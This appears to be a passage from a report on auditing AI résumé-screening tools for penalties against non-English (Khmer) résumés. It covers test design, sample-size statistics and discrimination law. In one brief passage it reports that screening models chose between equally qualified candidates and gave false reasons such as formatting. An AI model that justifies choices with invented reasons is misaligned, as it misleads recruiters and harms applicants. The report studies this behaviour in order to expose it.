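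These results suggest two safeguards for a language test. The auditor needs a baseline for how much harmless rewording changes the top five. If rewording removes 45% of the top five and a change to Khmer removes 60%, most of the movement has nothing to do with Khmer. The auditor should also test the change in both directions. With mistral-embed, replacing men's names with women's removed 63% of résumés from the top five, while the reverse removed only 28%. General instability would affect both directions about equally, so a difference that large points to a preference. Seshadri and colleagues used only English résumés and job postings, and they list other languages as future work.

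A screening system can give consistent results and still rank candidates badly. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each in five ways: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one polished by AI and one with a jumbled layout like those text extraction produces. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the small LLMs they tested, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs, but 30% of its comparisons came out differently when only the presentation changed. BM25, which matches words, changed only 4% of its comparisons but put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time.

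The 30% figure somewhat overstates the danger. A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom a tiny change in score can alter the result, and a move to or from a tie also counted as a change. Even so, translating a résumé changes its length, layout and style as well as its language, so a language test could also measure the effects of those changes.

### Matched résumés of known quality

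To compare qualified applicants, an auditor has to know who is qualified. Past hiring decisions are a poor guide because the recruiters may have been mistaken or prejudiced. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by constructing résumés with a known order of merit. They took 186 job descriptions, listed the required and preferred qualifications for each, and had an LLM write a résumé that met only the required ones. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The stronger résumé in a pair has every qualification the weaker one has and at least one more, so a recruiter has no reason to choose the weaker one.

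The LLMs under test could pick either candidate or decline to choose. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one 87% of the time if Claude had written the résumés and 93% if Gemini had. When they differed by three, it was right 99% of the time. GPT-4o mini's rates for a one-qualification difference were 50% and 59%. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then reviews the pair. Newer models probably do better, but the method doesn't depend on the model. Running the same test in English and Khmer would reveal whether a system credits an extra audit certificate in English but not in Khmer.

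Castleman and colleagues also treat fairness between groups as a separate property. They gave the models equally qualified candidates with different demographic details, so the right response was to decline to choose. Most models picked someone in more than 10% of cases, sometimes giving false reasons such as better formatting. When the models had to choose, they selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The study varied race and gender but not résumé language.

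For a language test, a translator would translate each English résumé into Khmer, and a second native speaker who knows the occupation would confirm that every title, date and qualification matches. Half the résumés should instead be written in Khmer and translated into English, so that the Khmer version isn't always the translation. Software can help with the checking. Chen and Xiao automatically rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill, and 505 of their 510 versions passed. This kind of check would miss a Khmer job title that is technically correct but that no Cambodian accountant would use.

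Auditors also have to use the same writing process for the résumés in both languages. Privacy International found that both platforms gave higher scores to a CV written by ChatGPT than to a person's own CV, even though ChatGPT's version didn't name any employers or universities. If an auditor used an LLM to write only the Khmer résumés, the AI style could raise their scores and hide a penalty for being in Khmer.

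### Names, employers and other clues

Both résumés in a pair should have the same name and employers. If the English version belongs to Emily Walker and the Khmer version to Sophea, the test can't show whether a difference in results comes from the language or the name. The name could appear in Latin letters in both versions, perhaps with the Khmer spelling beside it.

The effect of names varies too much between models for an auditor to correct for it afterwards. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, put names from eight locales, including Zulu, Twi, Japanese and Chinese names, on English résumés. They found no clear gender or racial bias in three GPT models, but bias persisted in all three versions of Mistral. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés,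 keeping the work history the same. All five LLMs estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés and instructions, found that five models favoured women.

Removing the name wouldn't hide the applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that LLMs could often infer ethnicity from the rest of a résumé even when the languages listed were the same. A language test only needs the background to be equally visible in both versions, so Sophea's English résumé should still mention Phnom Penh and list Khmer among her languages.

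With all this held constant, several versions of each résumé can separate the possible causes of a lower score:

| Version of Sophea's résumé | What a change from the original score can reflect |
|---|---|
| The same English file, scored again | Run error |
| English, reworded with the same facts | Wording and run error |
| Khmer, checked by native speakers | Language, wording and run error |
| Khmer, translated by the employer's system | Translation, wording and run error |

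The best estimate of the language effect is the average difference in results between the Khmer version and the reworded English one across many applicants. The last version shows how much of the loss the employer's own translation step recovers.

### A mixed pool and repeated runs

The auditor then has to rank the matched résumés in a mixed pool. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a method for studying demographic bias that also suits this test. The auditor replaces one CV in the pool with its altered version, scores it again and leaves everyone else's scores fixed. If Sophea ranks 8th in English and 31st in Khmer against the same competitors, the drop can't be due to changes in their scores. This works when software scores each résumé separately. An LLM that compares several résumés at once may also rate the others differently when one changes, so the auditor would have to rerun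 the whole pool and shuffle the order.

As the Thai job-title searches showed, testing each language separately can hide a language preference. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup with a similar limitation. It creates a neutral résumé for each candidate and nine versions with different demographic details, then ranks each version only against the same version of other candidates. The audit also compares raw scores, which would reveal a penalty for one version. But its system converts every résumé into English fields before ranking, so the audit doesn't test the effect of ranking résumés in their original languages.

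In ManpowerGroup's method, Yashwant and colleagues include both candidates who fit the job and candidates who don't, a feature well worth copying. Without the unqualified candidates, a system could pass by giving high scores to every résumé from a particular group. In a language test, unqualified applicants would show whether the software gives overly high scores to Khmer résumés it can't read properly.

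The shortlist also needs a realistic number of places. In *Beyond the Name*, most models recommended every candidate, which left no differences between groups to measure. If a recruiter can interview only 20 people, a test in which everyone passes doesn't show how the software would choose those 20.

Repeating each run separates errors that vary between runs from differences that persist. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had LLMs choose between two candidates 20 times for each combination of race, gender and age, swapping the order of the candidates halfway through. But repeated runs with one résumé provide evidence about only that résumé. If the software misreads Sophea's job title, it may do so every time, and finding out whether the mistake is typical of Khmer requires testing other people's résumés.

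### Fourteen English résumés and nine Khmer ones

Suppose that an auditor tests 20 qualified applicants in both languages, and the system shortlists 14 of the English versions and 9 of the Khmer ones. The selection-rate ratio is:

(9/20) / (14/20) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64

That is well below 0.8, the mark set by the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting differences in selection that deserve scrutiny. But 20 applicants are too few to rule out chance. A standard test treats the résumés as two separate groups and divides the difference between their rates by the amount of variation to expect from chance. The overall selection rate is 23/40, or 0.575, so:

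z = (0.70 − 0.45) / √(0.575 × 0.425 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 1.60

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance alone about 5% of the time. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.37 to 1.13, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for Khmer résumés to a slight advantage.

The number of résumés needed depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. If the true rates are 70% and 45%, the number per language for 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) is roughly:

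n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.70 − 0.45)² ≈ 57

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 61, so about 60 independent résumés per language is a sensible target. With only 20, the power is about 35%, and the auditor would miss this large gap about two times in three. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more résumés. If the true rates were 70% and 56%, exactly at the four-fifths mark, the auditor would need about 190 per language.

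Matched résumés allow a more efficient calculation because each applicant appears in both languages. McNemar's test uses only the applicants whose result changes with the language. In the clearest case that fits these totals, nine applicants pass in both languages, five pass only in English and none pass only in Khmer. If language made no difference, each of those five results would be equally likely to favor either language, and the chance of all five favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. Even this case narrowly misses the 5% threshold, so 20 pairs can't be conclusive with these totals.

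Pairing could reduce the number of applicants needed. If 30% of applicants passed only in English and 5% only in Khmer, about 42 applicants would give 80% power. If the two decisions about each applicant were unrelated, the auditor would need about 63, so pairing wouldn't reduce the number. Planning for 60 is therefore safer, ideally across several vacancies so that the result doesn't depend on one odd job description.

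An employer who tests many languages also has to expect false alarms. With 20 languages and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% even if the software treats every language equally, assuming the tests are independent. Statistical corrections can reduce that risk, but they make real gaps harder to detect. The auditor could instead treat the first round as preliminary and repeat the test with new résumés for any language with a significant result.

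### Why pooled results can hide a disadvantage

Records of real applications can show what happens outside a constructed test, but the way an auditor groups them matters. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study led from Stanford University, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the results of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, had assessed all the applicants using online games instead of résumés. The study therefore does not directly test the effect of language, but the way applications are grouped matters for résumé screening too.

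Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The researchers also examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of tests, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Without the correction, the figures were 17.6% and 8.5%.

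The affected positions drew 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives these as percentages of applicants, but in the paper they are percentages of applications. The paper found that 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position with an adverse impact on their group.

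A screening system could shortlist résumés in two languages at the same rate overall but at different rates for particular jobs. For example, a firm might shortlist 40 of 50 Khmer résumés and 30 of 50 English ones for warehouse jobs, but 15 of 50 Khmer résumés and 25 of 50 English ones for accounting jobs. Overall, it shortlists 55 of 100 résumés in each language, so the ratio of the Khmer rate to the English rate is 1. For accounting alone, the ratio is 0.60, and the difference is just statistically significant (z = 2.04). Warehouse résumés may be easier for the software because they use common words, while accounting résumés contain the specialised titles that are hardest to translate.

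An employer with six Khmer applicants per vacancy has too few to run this check on its own records. The records also don't show whether the English and Khmer applicants were equally suitable. Constructed résumés solve both problems, although they are tidier than real ones. As a further check, a vendor could pool anonymised results from many customers, provided it kept the occupations separate.

The pymetrics data also suggest that errors can affect the same person at several employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. If several firms used software that misread the same Khmer job title, Sophea could be rejected by all of them for the same reason.

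### The closest existing audits

The closest study to an audit of résumé language comes from Malt, a French freelancing platform. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) generated 4,019 freelancer profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. For 669 of them, they also created a twin that differed only in grammatical gender, for example in pronouns and the endings of job titles. They then checked whether each profile and its twin ranked equally well for 200 project descriptions.

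The table gives results for four of the 11 embedding models. Each figure is the share of cases in which both twins reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. A figure of 1.00 means the gender edit never changed whether a résumé reached the top ten.

| Model | English | Dutch | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
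| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| BGE-M3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| E5 (large) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Jouanneau and colleagues compared men's and women's profiles within each language. Every model looked perfectly stable in English, but E5 was very unstable in French, so an employer who had tested E5 for gender bias only in English would have missed the problem. However, switching a profile's gender changed only a few pronouns in English, while in French it also changed job titles and adjectives. Because the edits differed and the study never compared the same profile in two languages, the results don't show that the models understand French less well or that French applicants get fewer places.

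Their data could still support a first test of résumé language. An LLM has graded how well every profile suits every search, so a researcher could check whether equally suitable French and English profiles rank equally high. The grades are a weak point because three people checked only 80 of them, and the LLM could have graded some languages more generously than others. The profiles also cover mainly technology jobs in five well-supported European languages.

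Other audits have tested a single language or none. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with French instructions and left other languages to future work. To assess whether a matching system penalises people who use non-standard language, *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) traces which information the system passes on. It finds no route for discrimination within the matching itself, because the system extracts job titles but not the names of employers or schools. This finding assumes that the system extracts job titles equally well from every résumé, which a test would have to establish for résumés in Khmer.

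## What discrimination and AI law says about language in hiring software

An audit could show that a system ranks Khmer résumés below equally good English ones. That alone wouldn't make the ranking unlawful, because most discrimination laws don't list language as a protected characteristic. Sophea would usually have to connect her treatment to her national origin, ethnicity or race.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

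Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A recruiter who filters out Khmer résumés to avoid hiring Cambodians discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the US, means applying the same practice to everyone when that practice disadvantages one group without enough justification. Software that reads Khmer badly is more likely to cause the indirect kind, since nobody has to intend the result.

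The main US law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with performing the job. The Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent didn't excuse them. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

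Title VII, Britain's Equality Act and the EU's Race Equality Directive don't list language as a protected characteristic. One reason is that many jobs require a particular language, while hardly any require a particular ethnicity. People can also learn a language, but they can't change their ancestry. Still, language and ancestry are closely linked. The *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National Origin* (1980), issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, include discrimination based on the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. In a statement on national origin, the EEOC (2025) also listed ethnicity and accent as possible grounds for a claim.

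Bilingual applicants have a weaker case. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a federal appeals court rejected a bilingual salesman's challenge to an English-only rule, partly because he could choose which language to speak. An employer could similarly argue that Sophea, who speaks English, chose to write in Khmer. She could reply that the firm accepted her file without warning her that the choice would affect her rank. An applicant who knows little English and wants a job that doesn't require it has a stronger case because they had no real choice of language.

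### When an employer may require English

Under the EEOC guidance described in Law and the Workplace's *EEOC Issues Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016), an employer may reject someone for an accent only if the job requires effective spoken English and the accent materially interferes with communication. An employer may require fluent English only if the position needs it. The law firm Winston & Strawn adds that employers should assess the required level of English for each job, because applying one standard to very different positions, or asking for more English than a position needs, may violate Title VII.

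Suppose a firm wants an accountant to explain its results to English-speaking investors. It can lawfully require fluent English, but the language of a résumé is poor evidence of fluency. Software that ranks Sophea low because it can't read her Khmer résumé therefore doesn't apply the firm's requirement. The firm could ask for applications in English, which it could easily justify for this job, and test shortlisted candidates' fluency.

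Now suppose that Sophea has moved to Long Beach, California, which has a large Cambodian community, and has permission to work there. A food importer needs a bookkeeper to deal with suppliers and colleagues who all work in Khmer. The job doesn't require English, but the importer's software reads only English well. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by national origin or another protected characteristic.
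2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

The first step is harder than it looks because the law compares national origin groups, while the software's fault affects résumé languages. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of English résumés and 10% of equally good Khmer ones, and that everyone outside the Cambodian group writes in English. The result for 100 applicants of Cambodian origin depends on how many write in Khmer:

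| Applicants of Cambodian origin writing in Khmer | Group's selection rate | Ratio to other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 18% | 0.60 |
| 20 of 100 | 26% | 0.87 |

In both cases, the software selects Khmer résumés at a third of the rate for English ones. But in the second case, the national origin ratio is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so a standard check would not flag a problem.

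At the second step, the importer could say that it needs software to handle the volume of applications. This justifies screening in general, but not making an applicant's rank depend on a language skill that the job doesn't use. At the third step, Sophea could propose machine translation, which costs little apart from the staff time to check it. She would need evidence that it reduces the disparity.

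The test in British law is whether the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and the courts don't accept saving money alone as a legitimate aim. The importer would probably find it harder to defend its software under that test than under the one US federal officials now favour.

### US federal policy on disparate impact

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will start basing decisions on race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In 2009, the Supreme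 Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intent. It says an employer passes the second step if the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. At the third step, the applicant's alternative has to be equally effective once its costs are included. The Long Beach importer could argue that its software is convenient and count the hours spent checking translations as a cost of Sophea's proposal. But the office would still allow claims against arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job, and ranking a bookkeeper low because the software can't read her qualifications might be such a practice.

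Under the opinion's reasoning, even a neutral-looking remedy can be intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to change the racial balance of its workforce. An employer that reserved five places on a shortlist for Khmer résumés might face that accusation, but it would have a better defence if it instead improved its translations to judge qualifications accurately.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. Employers can therefore still lose disparate-impact cases in court. The opinion matters more for enforcement. The EEOC had already decided to stop investigating such claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan and warned of biases in AI hiring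 tools.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines that connect language to national origin. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes proposals to rescind both the 1980 national origin guidelines and the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In late August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *EEOC's 2026 National Enforcement Plan and Related Actions* (2026) still described the withdrawal of the national origin guidelines as expected. Neither change would repeal Title VII, and private applicants and state agencies could still sue. But an applicant like Sophea would lose the help of a federal investigator, and her lawyer would have less official guidance to cite.

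### Rules for automated hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring tools each year, and to publish a summary of the results. Audits report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by national origin or language. Sophea would count as Asian, along with many applicants who write in English, so a penalty for Khmer might not show up in the average, as happened in Long Beach. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio for tools to meet.

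California doesn't require such audits, but its discrimination law covers language more directly. The state's regulations define national origin to include linguistic characteristics, and an employer has to justify an English requirement by business necessity. Since October 2025, the regulations have also explicitly covered automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. An employer that never tested its software on Khmer résumés would therefore have a weaker defence against a discrimination claim in Long Beach.

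Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, listed limited English proficiency as a separate ground of algorithmic discrimination, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developer has to use data that sufficiently represent the people the system will assess, examine the data for bias, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with its performance for specific groups where appropriate. A vendor that tested a system only in English but advertised it for résumés in any language would have trouble meeting these duties. It could avoid much of the problem by limiting the system's stated purpose to English résumés. The duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

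South Africa's Employment Equity Act of 1998 explicitly protects language, alongside race and ethnic origin, and covers job applicants as well as employees. An applicant who wrote in isiZulu, a language with far less digital text than English, could base a claim on how the software treats isiZulu résumés compared with English ones, without first showing that it disadvantages Zulu people as a group. The employer could defend the practice by showing that English was an inherent requirement of the job. That defence would work for an accountant who speaks to investors, but probably not for a bookkeeper.

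### Claims against software companies

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether a software company can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

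In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that discrimination law covers employers but not their software suppliers. Title VII defines an employer to include its agents, and she held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, hadn't adequately alleged that it found workers for its customers.

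Lin also considered a vendor that deliberately screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. The employers wouldn't have intended to discriminate, so without agent liability nobody would be responsible for the intentional discrimination. Similar reasoning could help an applicant whose résumé is in Khmer. A vendor may know that its parser loses Khmer job titles even if its customers don't know, although knowing about a fault isn't the same as intending to harm Cambodians.

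In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. This is weak evidence that the claim has merit, because the standard at that stage is low and employers typically challenge the collective again later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring and that its software considers only job qualifications.

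None of the claims concerns language, but one ruling shows how hard a language claim could be to prove. The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data. An applicant might therefore be unable to learn whether a vendor had ever tested its software on Khmer, and might have to request records from each employer separately.

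In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a separate complaint involving speech recognition with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC. It did so on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit, a software company. She had taken a recorded interview on a platform made by HireVue, and Intuit had refused her request for human captioning. The ACLU argues that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and for some non-white speakers. HireVue denies that Intuit used AI to assess the interview. The woman can rely on disability law, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, but Sophea has no equivalent right to a Khmer-speaking reviewer.

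### Applicants, employers and vendors in different countries

Suppose Sophea is still in Phnom Penh, the employer is in Texas and the software company is in California. Her options depend first on where she would work.

Title VII doesn't cover non-US citizens working outside the US, so if one applies for a job in Phnom Penh, a claim against the employer would fall mainly under Cambodian law. Cambodia's Labour Law prohibits hiring discrimination based on race, colour and social origin, among other grounds, but doesn't mention language.

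If the job is in Texas, Title VII would protect an applicant once she worked there, but it's less certain to protect her while she applies from abroad. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the US age discrimination law didn't cover a Mexican citizen who had applied from Mexico for farm work in North Carolina. A court might apply the same reasoning to Title VII. The employer could also reject her for a lawful reason unrelated to the software, such as her lack of permission to work in the US.

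The software company's location may give her another option. In June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California law doesn't apply when the company screens people outside the state for jobs in other states and countries, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and controlled its tools from California and did the screening there. Maatman and colleagues, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that a vendor can be directly liable for its own conduct under California law, even if its customer is not.

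Sophea could try to sue the vendor on this basis for national origin discrimination. But she would be relying on an early ruling that assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and she would still have to prove the disparity. The decision itself must also be connected to California. Bloomberg Law's *Workday Mostly Beats Former Employee's Bias, Retaliation Lawsuit* (2025) reports on a Workday lawyer who worked from home in Maryland. Another judge in the same court dismissed his state-law claims in 2025 because he hadn't linked the alleged discrimination to California.

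If the employer were in Germany, the AI Act could cover the Californian vendor because the employer would use the vendor's results in the EU. Once the high-risk duties applied, Sophea could complain to a national regulator, but she would need German discrimination law to get compensation because the act itself wouldn't entitle her to it.

These options all require Sophea to know what happened. An applicant who gets a standard rejection usually can't tell which software ranked her, let alone that it misread her job title. Few people would hire a lawyer in another country to find out, so a regulator or a well-funded group would probably have to bring the first case.

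### Whether to require results by language

The best argument for making companies report results by language is that the existing categories can hide differences between languages. The Long Beach software selected Khmer résumés at a third of the English rate while the national origin ratio looked acceptable. Published results would also let employers compare products and give vendors a commercial reason to improve their software in the languages it handles badly. Applicants could learn about faults without filing a lawsuit, in which the vendor could keep its tests confidential.

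Cost is a serious objection. Detecting a large gap takes about 60 matched résumés per language, by the earlier calculation, so testing ESCO's 28 languages, which don't include Khmer, would take 1,680. If preparing and checking each résumé cost $50, the total would be $84,000 for one occupation and $420,000 for five. A vendor with thousands of customers could spread that cost among them, but a small employer couldn't afford it. Testing many languages also produces false alarms, and a company that publishes one may lose customers over a gap that doesn't exist.

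If the law required a test for every language an employer accepted, employers might also respond by accepting only English, since that would be the cheapest way to comply. Sophea would then have to translate her résumé herself, and someone who couldn't do so might not apply. Audits of the remaining English résumés would show no language gap. Discrimination law limits this response somewhat, because an English-only application rule can itself have a disparate impact, but the current federal reading of business necessity makes the rule easier to defend.

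Putting the duty on vendors would weaken that incentive, since an employer wouldn't save anything by refusing résumés in Khmer. A vendor could publish results for the languages its customers receive most often and list every other language as untested. The software could then send résumés in untested languages to a person, or translate them and mark the translation as unchecked, instead of giving them a score that looks as reliable as any other. Listing Khmer as untested would cost the vendor almost nothing, and the label would at least give a recruiter a reason to open Sophea's file.
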